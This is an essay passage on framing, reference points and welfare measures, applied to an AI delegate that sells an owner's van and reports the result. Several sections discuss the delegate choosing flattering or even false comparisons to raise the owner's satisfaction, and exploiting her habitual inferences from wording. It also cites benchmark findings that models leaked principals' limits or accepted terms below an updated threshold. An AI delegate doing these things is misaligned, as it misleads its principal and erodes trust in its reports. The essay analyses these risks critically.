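Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, called this requirement *invariance* and considered it essential to any theory of how people ought to choose. They concluded that, because people often violate it, no single theory can describe both how people choose and how they should. They added that people respect invariance when they can easily see that it applies. An owner who read "90 per cent of your target" directly above "10 per cent short of your target" would probably treat the two as the same.

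The argument works best for pairs like that, where each description follows from the other. "$1,500 more than the opening offer" and "$1,000 less than your target" state different facts, and an owner who learns one of them for the first time could reasonably change her mind. A test of invariance should therefore use an owner who already knows all five prices, so that the report changes only which one she thinks about.

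McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, object that the argument assumes there is always one right answer. Theories of rational choice usually include an axiom called *completeness*, under which a person given any two options either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. The owner would then have a price, exact to the cent, at which she would not care whether she sold the van or kept it. Few people have such a price for anything. McKenzie and colleagues give the example of someone who values a hat at somewhere between $10 and $20.

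Suppose the owner values keeping her van at somewhere between $8,700 and $9,300. That range doesn't settle whether she should sell for $9,000, so she could agree after one report and refuse after another without choosing anything worse by her own standards. She may be just as undecided at $9,050, whereas an owner who was exactly indifferent at $9,000 would sell for the extra $50.

But vague values excuse only some reversals. In *Incomplete Preferences and Rational Framing Effects* (2022), Sher and McKenzie require that people never choose an option that is definitely worse than another. The simplified scoring breaks this condition when the opening offer leads the owner to endorse a price below the other buyer's $8,000. It does so again when she rejects $10,000 because she is thinking only of the $12,000 she paid, although she could accept, buy a similar van for $9,200 and keep $800. Unless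 she is attached to this particular van, rejecting the $10,000 is a mistake, however vaguely she values the van.

Some well-known reversals are also weaker evidence of a mistake than they seem. In the plant-closing problem that Neale and Bazerman describe, both plans save 2,000 jobs on average. A manager who cares only about that average is indifferent between the plans, and can pick either one under either framing without making a mistake. McKenzie and colleagues point out that this is true of any problem whose options have equal expected value.

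Defenders of invariance have sometimes argued that most people want their choices to obey it, but the evidence is mixed. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez notes in *Against extensionality* (2022) that people typically back away from a choice when someone points out that a frame influenced it. McKenzie and colleagues, however, report that participants often see nothing unreasonable in responding differently to different frames, and that hearing arguments for and against invariance hardly changes their views. Both findings could be true, since a person can revise a choice without thinking it was unreasonable. Whatever the owner thinks of invariance, $7,800 is still a worse result than $8,000.

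### Feelings as consequences

Someone can accept that a verdict should depend on consequences and still deny that two reports of the same price have the same consequences. An owner enjoys a $9,000 sale if the report leads her to compare the price with the opening offer, but is disappointed if it leads her to think about her target. Those feelings are among the consequences for her, so different verdicts on the same $9,000 may both be right.

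Kahneman and Tversky (1984), in *Choices, values, and frames*, distinguished the value of an outcome to the person making a decision from its value to the person who experiences it. They also observed that people may accept a bad outcome if they regard it as a cost but not if they regard it as an uncompensated loss. If the owner thinks of the missing $3,000 as the cost of driving the van for years, she may hardly mind it.

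Reck and Seibold (2026), in *The Welfare Economics of Reference Dependence*, made the first formal analysis of how well off people are when they judge outcomes against a reference point. They do not try to prove that the feelings count or that they don't. Instead they represent the answer by a number π, the *normative weight*, and work out what follows from each value. In the 2023 working paper, Reck and Seibold describe a consumer who acts on one formula and whose real interest follows another:

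What she acts on: U = u(x) + y + v(x, r)

Her real interest: U* = u(x) + y + πv(x, r)

Here x is the amount of some good, u(x) is what that amount is worth in itself, y is the money she has left for everything else, and v(x, r) is the gain or loss she feels from comparing x with the reference point r. If π is 0, the felt gain or loss is a bias, and a good adviser would ignore it. If π is 1, it is a preference like any other. Reck and Seibold allow only these two values. The van example below uses values in between, which represent the view that such feelings count, but less than money does.

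For the van, the $1,000 above the walk-away point takes the place of u(x) + y, so the sale is worth 1,000 + πv.

| Comparison | v | π = 0 | π = 0.5 | π = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer's opening offer, $7,500 | +1,500 | 1,000 | 1,750 | 2,500 |
| Other buyer's offer, $8,000 | +1,000 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| Market price, $9,200 | −400 | 1,000 | 800 | 600 |
| Target, $10,000 | −2,000 | 1,000 | 0 | −1,000 |
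| Price she once paid, $12,000 | −6,000 | 1,000 | −2,000 | −5,000 |

If π is 0, the sale is worth the same whatever she compares it with, as invariance requires. The higher π is, the more the sale's value varies with the comparison. She can reach a verdict without knowing π exactly. If π is below one sixth, the sale is worth having under every comparison. If it is between one sixth and one half, the sale looks like a bad deal only when she compares it with the price she once paid.

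One reason to keep π low would be that the pain of a loss is imaginary. Reck and Seibold mention a 2006 study by Kermer and colleagues in which people avoided losses because they wrongly expected them to hurt. More recent work suggests that the pain is real and that people can reduce it by regulating their emotions. The difference between expected and actual pain matters most before a sale. An owner who refuses $9,000 because she expects months of regret if she accepts may be wrong about the regret, but an owner who feels bad after reading about a finished sale is not making a prediction.

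### A later normal retirement age

Reck and Seibold applied the normative weight to retirement in Germany, where the pension system presents one age as the "normal" time to retire. Among workers born in 1946, about thirty times as many retired in the exact month they reached that age as the pattern at other ages would predict. Workers seem to treat that age as a reference point and to regard retiring any later as a loss of leisure.

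The researchers simulated raising the normal age from 65 to 66. On average, workers retired 4.5 months later. Counting public finances, the reform was worth €7,638 per worker if π is 0 and €8,749 if π is 1, so it is worthwhile in both cases, but for different reasons. If π is 0, workers had been retiring too early because of a bias, which the reform partly corrects. If π is 1, the comparison with the normal age matters in itself, and someone who retires at 67 is now one year past that age instead of two. The simulation values this improvement at €7,946 per worker, although the felt loss from working longer offsets €6,835 of that.

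By contrast, a larger pension bonus for working past the normal age, which also delayed retirement by 4.5 months, was worth €8,219 per worker if π is 0 but cost €523 per worker if π is 1. Workers earned more but retired later relative to an unchanged reference point.

Under the usual assumptions about loss aversion, Reck and Seibold find that lowering a reference point never makes a person worse off, whatever the value of π. A higher normal age, for example, lowers the reference point for leisure. But their consumer faces a fixed price, while the van owner's target affects the price she gets. Cutting that target by $1,000 costs her $200 on the rough estimate used earlier, so a delegate should not always try to lower its principal's target. If π is 0, she gets nothing in return unless the lower target also stops her from turning down a good offer. Once the van has been sold, neither the price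 nor her choice can change, so a lower reference point helps her only if her feelings count.

### When a flattering report does her good

If the owner's feelings do count in full, a delegate makes her better off by reporting a low comparison, and the lower the better. Reck and Seibold's supplemental appendix gives minus infinity as the ideal reference point for a person who enjoys gains and whose feelings have a weight of 1. A delegate that got the owner to compare $9,000 with $0 would raise the value of the sale to 10,000. A lie would work as well as the truth, so if she falsely believed that the buyer had opened at $5,000, the sale would be worth 5,000.

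Reck and Seibold face the same difficulty, because their simplest model implies that Germany should set the normal retirement age as high as possible. They answer that workers may not believe in a normal age of 80. People may also have a reference point for income, which would make a higher normal age unpleasant for those who retire before it. The 2026 version of the paper claims benefits only for "local" increases in the normal age. A principal's disbelief would also limit which reference points a delegate could use, but the $7,500 offer is both believable and true.

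The problem is smaller if people feel only losses. Any comparison at or below $9,000 would then leave the owner with no loss, and hearing about the $7,500 would do her no more good than hearing about the $8,000. Reck and Seibold prove that we cannot tell from people's choices whether gains also please them, but satisfaction ratings can help. Novemsky and Schweitzer's coin buyers were happier when they heard that a friend had paid more than when they heard no friend's price, so a good comparison does seem to give pleasure.

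Time might also reduce the problem, because the owner will still have the money after she has stopped thinking about the report. Suppose a feeling counts in full only if it lasts a year, and hers halves every week. It would then average just under 3 per cent of its initial strength over the year. Even with π at 1, the five values of the sale would all lie between about 830 and 1,040, and she should approve of it under every comparison. The feeling would count for more if it kept coming back, for example because she passes a dealer's yard full of similar vans on her way to work.

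A flattering report could also leave the owner worse off if she later learns more, but only when her anger at having been misled outweighs how much better she felt before finding out. Suppose similar vans sell for $9,800, but the report mentions only the opening offer. She feels a gain of 1,500 until she finds out, and then a loss of 1,600. An honest report would have given her the loss of 1,600 from the start. If she finds out halfway through the period in which the feeling counts, she averages −50 with the flattering report and −1,600 with the honest one, so the flattering report is worse only if her anger lowers that average by more than 1,550. If she finds out a tenth of the way through, her anger has to lower it by only a little more than 310.

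Under this scoring, it is also not a mistake for a satisfied owner to rehire a poor delegate. Suppose one delegate sells vans for $8,800 and mentions the $7,500 opening offer, while another sells them for $9,000 and mentions the market price of $9,200. The first sale is worth 800 + 1,300π to the owner and the second 1,000 − 400π, so the first is worth more whenever π is above about 0.12. After ten such sales, she would have $2,000 less than with the other delegate but would still be better off by this measure. Someone who finds that absurd has to set π very low or exclude some feelings from the count.

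There is a good reason to exclude some of her feelings. The owner wants the report partly to judge the sale and decide whom to hire next, and pleasure that depends on her not thinking about the market price defeats that purpose. Suppose the only feelings that count are those she would have after considering every relevant comparison. Choosing better weights is a separate problem, but with the equal weights used earlier for all five comparisons, the felt part is −1,180 and the sale is worth 1,000 − 1,180π, whichever report she reads. Her feelings still count, but they no longer justify a verdict that changes with the report.

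A defender of π = 1 can also accept that flattery makes the owner better off but deny that the delegate is allowed to flatter her. The formula measures how well things go for her, not whether her delegate treated her properly, and misleading someone can wrong her even if she never finds out and enjoys the result. This removes much of the awkwardness, but it also means a developer cannot justify a delegate's reports by the satisfaction they produce.

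### What a choice of words reveals

So far the comparison has mattered only through the owner's feelings, but it may also be evidence. In *Framing Effects*, Sher and McKenzie point out that how a person chooses to describe something usually depends on what that person knows. If listeners can learn something relevant from the choice, they can reasonably react differently to two descriptions, even when each follows logically from the other. Sher and McKenzie call such descriptions logically equivalent but not *information equivalent*. In an earlier paper (2006), they called the way a choice of description conveys information *information leakage*.

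People describing a research team are more likely to mention its successes if they think it is generally impressive, and its failures if they think it is incompetent. In a 1989 experiment, participants gave more money to a team when they read its success rate than when they read the matching failure rate. That looks irrational if the two figures give the reader the same information, but less so if the wording reflects the opinion of someone who knows the team.

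Suppose half of all van sales are good for the seller and half are poor. Suppose also that human agents describe 80 per cent of the good sales, but only 40 per cent of the poor ones, as a share of the target reached, and describe the rest by the shortfall. An owner who reads "90 per cent of your target" can then infer a 67 per cent chance that the sale was good. If an AI delegate uses that wording for every sale, the chance stays at 50 per cent. An owner who reads its report as she would a human agent's will be too optimistic, even though the report is true. Her habit of drawing that inference was reasonable, and the delegate took advantage of it.

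If a human agent's report left out the market price, she could take that as a warning, because an agent who had beaten the market would probably say so. She could learn nothing about the market from the same omission by a delegate that always picks the largest gain to mention, because it would mention the $7,500 whether similar vans sold for $8,900 or $9,800.

Information leakage cannot explain every effect of a comparison. Galinsky and colleagues reminded negotiators of their own best alternative, which the negotiators already knew. A defender of the leakage account could answer that the reminder hinted that the alternative was the right comparison. That is possible, but such a hint is a weak reason for satisfaction to change. Sher and McKenzie make their claim mainly for descriptions of a single quality, such as calling beef lean or fatty. They leave open whether it extends to risky choices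 and how flexibly listeners use such clues.

People may also respond to wording out of habit, without reasoning about it. McKenzie and colleagues think this habit can still serve people well. They borrow the psychologist David Funder's distinction between an *error*, which is a departure from a rational standard in an artificial experiment, and a *mistake*, which is a bad judgment with real consequences. They illustrate it with a drawing of two tables whose tops have the same shape on the page, though one looks longer and narrower. Viewers interpret the drawing as a view of real tables, and their judgment would be right if the tables were real. One man who had been blind from the age of three until surgery some forty years later did not see the illusion, because he had trouble interpreting what he saw.

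If wording never influenced an owner, she might likewise miss what an honest estate agent was conveying. But letting wording influence her is reliable only when speakers choose their words roughly as other people do, and a delegate trained on users' approval may not. She would then be making mistakes in Funder's sense with her own money.

### Two descriptions, two reasons

Bermúdez defends people who know that two descriptions fit the same outcome and still value it differently under each. Some decisions involve several values that a person cannot reduce to one scale. A description can make one of those values prominent, along with the emotions that go with it. If a complicated situation deserves a complicated response, he argues, it can be rational to prefer an outcome to an alternative under one description and to prefer the alternative under another. He calls this pattern *quasi-cyclical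 preferences*.

He takes an example from Aeschylus, in which Agamemnon's fleet cannot sail to Troy unless Agamemnon sacrifices his daughter Iphigenia. Agamemnon would rather follow the will of the goddess Artemis than fail his ships and people, but he would rather fail them than murder his daughter. He already knows that following Artemis and murdering Iphigenia are the same act, so pointing this out would not resolve his conflict. Participants in most framing experiments, by contrast, do not realise that the two versions of the problem are equivalent.

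The difficulty is that Agamemnon must either kill Iphigenia or not, and he can't kill her under only one description. If he knows that both descriptions refer to the same act, opposite preferences about it leave him without a decision, so they look more like an unfinished judgment than a rational one.

In reply, Sher and McKenzie give up part of Bermúdez's claim. They treat the two descriptions as two ways of ranking the options, each of which the person accepts when nothing else is at stake. When the rankings conflict and the person has no principle for reconciling them, there may be no settled fact about which option is better for that person. Considering the choice under both descriptions then helps the person find out what the conflict involves, but does not settle it. Sher and McKenzie acknowledge that the leading formal theories offer no guidance on how to settle it, because those theories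 assume that people have already combined their values.

Several of the van owner's verdicts on the sale seem to conflict but actually answer different questions. The other buyer's $8,000 helps her decide whether the sale left her better off. The market price helps her decide whether the delegate did a good job, and her target may show whether she can now do what she wanted the money for. She can be glad she sold, think poorly of the delegate and have to postpone her plans without contradicting herself. She makes a mistake if she uses a comparison to answer a question it has little bearing on, for example if she takes the $7,500 opening offer as proof that $9,000 was a good price.

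This defence covers only comparisons that reveal a reason. McKenzie and colleagues note that Bermúdez applies his theory to problems such as self-control, fairness and cooperation, but not to the simple risky choices in most experiments. A price that the owner remembers only because the report mentioned it first may not reflect anything she values.

### A $10,000 target with and without a debt

Two owners can have the same $10,000 target for different reasons. Suppose one has no savings, owes $10,000 on Friday, and must pay a $1,500 penalty if she is even a dollar short. The other has no debt and chose $10,000 because it is a round number. Each owner's delegate sells for $9,000.

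For the owner with the debt, the target marks a real change in her circumstances. Reck and Seibold call a sudden jump in value at one point a *notch* and distinguish it from the *kink* that loss aversion produces, where each dollar starts to count for more or less. They leave notches out of their model. Here the penalty causes the jump, so it belongs to the part of the formula that counts regardless of the value of π, and she can care about the $10,000 without any loss aversion.

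Even with the debt, $9,000 is better than the other buyer's $8,000, since she would pay the penalty either way. But the debt changes which risks are worth taking. Suppose that, before the sale, she could turn down the $9,000 and look for a buyer who would pay $10,000 by Friday, with the $8,000 to fall back on. Success would bring her $1,000 more and save the $1,500 penalty, and failure would cost her $1,000. On average, the risk is worth taking if her chance of success is above 29 per cent, compared with 50 per cent without the debt.

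The owner with the round number also needs a chance above 50 per cent. On the simplified scoring, her disappointment does not change that, whatever its weight, because all the possible prices are at or below her target and so each dollar counts equally. The target only makes her feel worse about a price she was right to accept. If she meant only "about ten thousand" and would have been content with $9,500, the shortfall is $500, and with π at 1 the value of the sale rises from −1,000 to 0.

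A round-number target can still matter for reasons other than money. A seller who has always sold things too cheaply may have promised herself that this time she would hold out for $10,000. Accepting $9,000 would break that promise, which may matter more to her than the missing $1,000. A debt of $10,000 need not create a threshold. If the lender would take $9,000 now and charge 10 per cent a year on the rest, being $1,000 short would cost her $100 over the year.

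A delegate could find out whether an owner has a real threshold at $10,000 by asking her, before it starts bargaining, what would be different for her at $9,900. The threshold is real if she would still have to pay the penalty, and probably not if she says that $9,900 would be fine. Her answer should also affect what the delegate reports. If it tells the owner with the debt only that it got $1,500 more than the opening offer, she may not look for the missing $1,000 in time. Borrowing that from a friend before Friday would save her the $1,500 penalty.

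## Reaching one verdict when frames disagree

Asking an owner what would be different at $9,900 helps if she has a real threshold. An owner without one may still approve of a $9,000 sale after one report and reject it after another. To reach a single verdict for someone like her, economists have proposed counting only the choices that no frame reverses, learning from people whose choices stay the same across frames, or giving one comparison priority. Critics doubt that a single verdict always exists.

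### Choices that no frame reverses

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) separate the options a person chooses between from the circumstances in which she chooses. They define an *ancillary condition*, such as exposure to an anchor, as a circumstance that can affect her choice but should not affect an outsider's view of what is good for her. They call one option *unambiguously* better than another if she never chooses the second when the first is available, whatever the ancillary conditions.

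The rule settles whether the van's owner should prefer $9,000 to the other buyer's $8,000, because she takes the $9,000 under all five comparisons. It is less helpful when she is only deciding whether to sell or keep the van. On the simplified scoring, she sells for anything above $7,750 if she compares the price with the opening offer, but only for more than $10,667 if she compares it with what she paid for the van. The table shows how the answer depends on which comparisons count.

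| Comparisons that count | She always sells above | She never sells below | Answer at $9,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | $10,667 | $7,750 | None |
| All except the price she once paid | $9,333 | $7,750 | None |
| Other buyer's offer, market price and target | $9,333 | $8,000 | None |
| Other buyer's offer and market price | $8,800 | $8,000 | Sell |
| Target and price she once paid | $10,667 | $9,333 | Keep |

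In later work, Bernheim accepts such gaps and does not try to narrow them. If the price someone will accept for an object varies from $3 to $5 depending on the frame, Bernheim concludes that owning it is worth between $3 and $5 to that person.

The rule never treats an option as inferior if the person would choose it under some condition that counts, and Bernheim and Rangel prove that any other rule with this property ranks fewer options. A series of improvements under the rule also never leads back to the option it started from.

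However, counting more conditions can only remove answers. Suppose the delegate mentions that a new van costs $45,000, and the owner then refuses every offer below $20,000. If that comparison counts, the rule no longer has an answer for any price between $10,667 and $20,000. So the rule needs a way to exclude some comparisons.

Bernheim and Rangel would exclude choices that people make when they misunderstand their options. They give the example of American visitors to Britain who look left before stepping into the road, although the traffic comes from the right. This doesn't show that the visitors want to be hit by a car. An owner makes the same kind of mistake if she approves of the sale because a report falsely puts similar vans at $8,600, or if she forgets about the other buyer while reading about the opening offer. But an owner who remembers all five prices and still minds missing her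 target has not misunderstood anything, so excluding the target would need a different argument.

The delegate could ask her which comparison she wants to use. Bernheim and Rangel point out that this is just another choice made under particular conditions. She may pick the target if the conversation began with the target, and the other buyer's offer if it began there. The delegate would have to judge that this choice should override her others, and her choices cannot justify that judgment. Asking her how she wants to pick the comparison would raise the same problem, as would every further question of this kind.

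It is also debatable whether a comparison is only a circumstance. If missing the target will bother her for months, the disappointment may be part of what she gets from the sale, and anyone who gives felt losses any normative weight would count it. Bernheim and Rangel leave room for analysts to disagree about what counts as a circumstance and what counts as part of the outcome.

### People who do not switch

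*Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) shows how to learn from many people who each see only one frame. Suppose a company that runs AI delegates has sold vans for a thousand owners on similar terms. It randomly sends half the owners a report that compares the price with their walk-away point, and 80 per cent endorse the sale. The others get a report that compares the price with their target, and 50 per cent endorse the sale.

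If the target report only ever makes people less favourable, the 50 per cent who endorse after reading it would also have endorsed after the other report. By the same reasoning, the 20 per cent who reject the sale after the walk-away report would reject it after either. The remaining 30 per cent switch. So 70 per cent of owners are consistent, and 50 of those 70, or 71 per cent, endorse. The method rests on four assumptions:

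- *Frame separability*: the report does not change which verdict is right for an owner. This fails if the disappointment that a report causes counts as part of the outcome.
- *Frame exogeneity*: which report an owner gets has nothing to do with her opinions. This fails if the delegate sends the walk-away report to owners it expects to complain.
- *The consistency principle*: owners who would give the same verdict after either report are right about what they prefer. This fails if both reports leave out a market price that would have changed their minds.
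- *Frame monotonicity*: the report pushes everyone it affects in the same direction.

Even with all four, the company learns nothing about what the switchers prefer. The share of all owners who favour the sale could be anywhere from 50 per cent, if none of the switchers really favours it, to 80 per cent, if all of them do. It would be 71 per cent only if switchers had the same preferences as everyone else.

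Monotonicity is doubtful for these two reports. In the restaurant experiment by Schaerer and colleagues, thinking about the minimum price pleased sellers with a weak outside offer and annoyed those with a strong one. Suppose 20 per cent of the van owners endorse only after the target report. Then 30 per cent always endorse, nobody always rejects, and the other 50 per cent switch in the expected direction. The survey results would be the same, but every consistent owner would endorse. Without monotonicity, between 71 and 100 per cent of consistent owners could endorse, and between 30 and 100 per cent of all owners.

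Goldin and Reck applied the method to an American health care and insurance firm that changed how employees joined its pension plan. Participation was 49 per cent when employees had to sign up and 86 per cent when the firm enrolled them unless they opted out. On the four assumptions, 63 per cent of employees would have made the same choice under either rule, and 78 per cent of those preferred to take part. The estimated share of all employees who preferred to take part depends heavily on further assumptions.

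| Assumption, in addition to the first three | Employees who prefer to take part |
|---|---|
| None | 35–100% |
| The default pushes everyone the same way | 49–86% |
| The same, and switchers are no keener on the plan than others | 49–78% |
| The same, and switchers match consistent employees of the same pay, age, sex and race | 75% |
| The same, and among similar employees only those with little at stake switch | 69% |

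A company could narrow the range by making some people less sensitive to the frame, for example by varying time pressure, as Goldin and Reck suggest. Suppose some owners get a day to think, and 75 per cent of them endorse the deal after the walk-away report and 60 per cent after the target report. Only 15 per cent now switch. The extra day has made another 15 per cent of owners consistent, and two-thirds of those endorse the deal. The share of all owners who want the deal must then lie between 60 and 75 per cent, provided that the extra day makes nobody less consistent and does not change what people want.

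We can infer little from this about one owner who approves after one report and disapproves after the other. She belongs to the 30 per cent whose preferences the method cannot identify, while the 71 per cent figure describes people who choose the same way under either frame. People who switch may be nearly indifferent. In the last row of the pension table, 56 per cent of switchers prefer to take part, compared with 78 per cent of consistent employees. Even an accurate figure for switchers would give only the odds that she favours the sale, when she wants to know whether she should favour it.

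### Giving one comparison priority

A principal could avoid the conflict by choosing one comparison to override the others. Her outside option is the best comparison when she is deciding whether to accept an offer. For example, an owner might hope for $10,000 when another buyer is offering $8,000. If she refuses $9,000 because she hoped for more, she may end up with $8,000, so she is better off accepting any offer above that than falling back on the other buyer. But even a sale at $8,001 would meet this standard, so meeting it shows almost nothing about how well her delegate bargained.

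The market price is a better test of the delegate, which cannot alter what other people paid but can choose which sales to call similar. Suppose nine vans like the owner's sold recently at $200 intervals from $8,400 to $10,000. The median is $9,200, so her $9,000 sale was $200 below the market. If the delegate uses only the three cheapest, which average $8,600, her sale looks $400 above the market. The owner has to decide in advance which sales will count if she wants to give the market price priority. She may also have good reason to take less than the market price if she needs the money this week.

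If she sets her target before the bargaining, nobody can choose it to suit the result, but she sets it when she knows least. If similar vans turn out to sell for $11,000, a sale at $10,000 meets her target but is still a poor deal. And if the delegate helped her set the target, it may have persuaded her to set it low.

Each comparison should take priority for a different question, and the target should take priority only if the owner can say why it matters. No experiment has shown that principals who follow this rule are happier or better off.

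### Thresholds with room to ask

A principal can also set more than one threshold. In *Faithful Delegates?*, the paper behind SovereignNegotiation-Bench, Liu (2026) gives each AI delegate two. The delegate may accept terms at or above the higher threshold without asking, must never accept terms below the lower one, and must ask its principal about anything in between.

The van's owner could set this band using Bernheim and Rangel's rule. If she counts the other buyer's offer, the market price and her target, the comparisons disagree only between $8,000 and $9,333. The delegate would sell without asking above $9,333, refuse anything below $8,000 and ask her about offers in between. The wording of the delegate's report could then affect the decision only within that range, so it would still matter for the $9,000 offer.

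Circumstances can change during bargaining, and in 30 per cent of Liu's situations the principal tightens the lower threshold at the third turn. Across 17 open-weight models, 13 per cent of the agreements reached after a change satisfied only the old threshold. If the van's other buyer raised the offer to $8,700 and the owner raised her limit to match, a delegate that then sold for $8,500 would make the same mistake. But framing can also affect her limit, and she might raise it because a message reminded her of the $12,000. The delegate could ask her what has changed, since a new offer is a reason to revise a limit, but a reminder of something she already knew usually is not.

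An agent given the principal's limit in writing can also reveal it to the other side. The models in Liu's test did so in 2 to 80 per cent of negotiations, depending on the model. A carefully scripted agent obtained 70 per cent of the possible gain on average, but none when Liu added one sentence stating the limit, because the simulated opponent then offered exactly that amount. Liu designed this opponent to be harsher than current language models, which often fail to exploit a known limit.

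The principals in the benchmark are computer programs that approve any offer at or above the current lower threshold, regardless of how the delegate describes it. The results therefore show how well delegates obey thresholds, but not whether thresholds make a person's verdict more stable.

### Whether there is a hidden verdict

Many economists treat conflicting choices as mistakes and try to work out what the person would have chosen without error. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* that there may be no such underlying preference to find. In the mug experiments, sellers valued a mug at more than twice what choosers did. Even if that difference seems unreasonable, it does not show which value is wrong.

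Infante and colleagues imagine a man called Joe who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria, depending on which is displayed more prominently. They compare him with SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but perfect attention, information, reasoning and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how the fruit would affect his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. If those facts do not settle how to weigh health against enjoyment, he may still feel drawn to whichever is at the front, and they find no principle of good reasoning that he would break by taking it. So even a perfect reasoner's choices could depend on the display, and Joe's inconsistency does not prove that he made an error.

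Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are clear mistakes, such as paying more than necessary for the same gas and electricity. A perfectly rational version of the van's owner would likewise take $9,000 over $8,000. But she might have no exact price for giving up a van she likes, as McKenzie and colleagues also argue.

The philosopher Hausman (2016) questions these criticisms. According to *‘On the Econ within’* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016), he argues that if Joe generally cares about his health and deeply regrets his sugar binges, we can infer that he prefers fruit. They reply that Joe's regret also depends on the situation. He regrets the cake in front of the mirror, but in the cafeteria he might equally have regretted leaving his money at home. Asking Joe which situation shows his true self does not help, because his answer may depend on where he is.

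Hausman also suggests presenting the options without bias. Infante and colleagues reply that two methods can both look unbiased and still give different results. For some pairs of options, people choose one when they compare the two directly but put a higher price on the other when they value each separately. An owner might choose a quick $9,000 over relisting the van, yet name a higher price for the chance to relist.

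Bernheim agrees with much of this criticism. He thinks people probably have no complete ranking of outcomes, and combine their various concerns only when they have to choose or answer a question. Psychologists call the results *constructed preferences*. He still thinks outsiders can identify some mistakes. Suppose someone who prefers apples to pears turns down a red box of apples for a yellow box that she thinks contains bananas. If the yellow box actually contains pears, she has made a mistake about what is in it. Similarly, an owner who rejects $9,000 for her van because she believes similar vans sell for $11,000 is wrong about what would happen if she relisted it. An outsider could correct her without a theory of what she truly wants.

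*On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics* (Thoma, 2021) explains why hidden preferences are a weak basis for overruling someone. If these preferences are actual states of mind, then everyone whose choices depend on a frame is acting against their own better judgment, which is implausible. If they are the preferences people would have in ideal conditions, they may have little to do with what people want now. For example, someone who already knew everything might not want to read, but that wouldn't justify taking books away from someone who doesn't.

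Thoma thinks Bernheim and Rangel's rule survives this objection, because it can leave options unranked where a person's concerns conflict. Robert Sugden prefers to judge only whether people have more options. On his view, a delegate that gets the $9,000 offer and keeps the $8,000 one open has helped the owner, whichever she takes. But this test gives no guidance once the van is sold, and it cannot rank two sets of options unless one includes everything in the other.

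If the critics are right, careful questioning will not always uncover a verdict the owner already had. She can still form one after reading the report, and it matters whether the delegate's wording determines it.

### Making verdicts less sensitive to the frame

Showing several comparisons together can weaken each of them. In Novemsky and Schweitzer's airport study, a friend's price affected buyers less when they also had an appraisal of the coin. When the appraisal was unfavourable, the friend's price hardly mattered, perhaps because buyers used the appraisal as their main comparison.

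People may also ignore most of what they see. Kahneman and Grant's students had two standards, and most seemed to use only one. Order can also matter. The negative AI summaries that Wang and colleagues tested had more influence when people read them before the reviews than after. A delegate that lists every comparison but puts the opening offer first may still get much of the benefit of mentioning only that offer.

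Placing opposite descriptions side by side helps people see that they are equivalent. But an owner who notices this may not change her mind, because people often see nothing wrong with responding differently to different frames, as McKenzie and colleagues report.

A favorable and an unfavorable comparison of the same size can still leave the owner with a slightly negative impression. A report might compare the $9,000 sale price with both the other buyer's $8,000 and the $10,000 target, showing a $1,000 gain and a $1,000 loss. If the owner gives the comparisons equal weight and losses count double, the felt part of her score is half of 1,000 minus half of 2,000, or −500.

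*Considering the opposite* means looking for reasons why a number might be wrong. If an anchor works by bringing supporting facts to mind, thinking of opposing facts should weaken it. In 2000, Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer tested this by asking German car experts to value a used car. Those who first argued against a suggested price were less influenced by it, but it still had some effect. A warning alone is less dependable, at least for language models. Takenami and colleagues found that it fully protected only one of the two reasoning models they tested.

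This method works better on estimates than on feelings. It could help an owner who has guessed from the $7,500 opening offer that her van is worth $8,500. It is less useful to an owner who knows the market price but is disappointed at missing her target, because she has no false estimate to correct.

The delegate could ask for a verdict, reverse the frame and ask again, but the first answer can influence the second. Goldin and Reck note that the order in which people see the frames may affect what they choose. Suppose 80 per cent of one group of owners endorse the sale after reading the walk-away report, and 70 per cent of the same group endorse it after then reading the target report. Few people appear to have switched. But if only 50 per cent of a separate group endorse the sale when they read the target report first, many in the first group were probably sticking to their first answer.

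A company can randomise which frame each person sees first and compare only the first answers, but a single owner has only one first answer. If her second answer matches it, she may have a firm view or may want to seem consistent. If it differs, the frame may have influenced her, or she may have taken the repeated question as a hint that her first answer was wrong. Waiting a few days between the questions might help, but she could learn something new in the meantime.

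The problem is smaller if she asks an AI model for a second opinion, because she can give it each wording in a separate session with no memory of the other. If the two recommendations differ, as they often did in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, she should not rely on either. Matching recommendations could still be wrong for other reasons.

### A report on the van

This evidence favours a report that gives the terms before any comparison, so that the owner can consider what she received before she reads how it measures up. The order of the comparisons should follow a rule that she and the delegate agreed on before the sale. Here they run from the lowest figure to the highest. Each has a source, which lets her check the number and see how the delegate chose it. The wording is the same for gains and losses, without adjectives such as "excellent" or "disappointing". A delegate that follows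 these rules could write:

> Your van sold for $9,000 on Friday. The buyer paid the full amount by bank transfer and has collected the van. There is no fee, and you have nothing left to do.

| Comparison | Amount | Sale price compared with it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| This buyer's opening offer | $7,500 | $1,500 higher | The buyer's first message, on Monday |
| Other buyer's firm offer | $8,000 | $1,000 higher | Written offer, open until Saturday |
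| Similar vans | $9,200 | $200 lower | Median of all nine local sales in the past 60 days, which ranged from $8,400 to $10,000 |
| Your target | $10,000 | $1,000 lower | Your instructions |
| Price you paid | $12,000 | $3,000 lower | Your purchase receipt |

> Two people made offers. One listing site rejected the advertisement, so people who use only that site did not see the van. The attached file contains all the messages with both buyers.

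Her verdict is still unsettled even with the report. On the simplified scoring with equal weights, she approves of the sale only if she ignores the $12,000. Before the sale, when neither she nor the delegate knows which choice would make the price look better, she could decide whether the report should include what she once paid.
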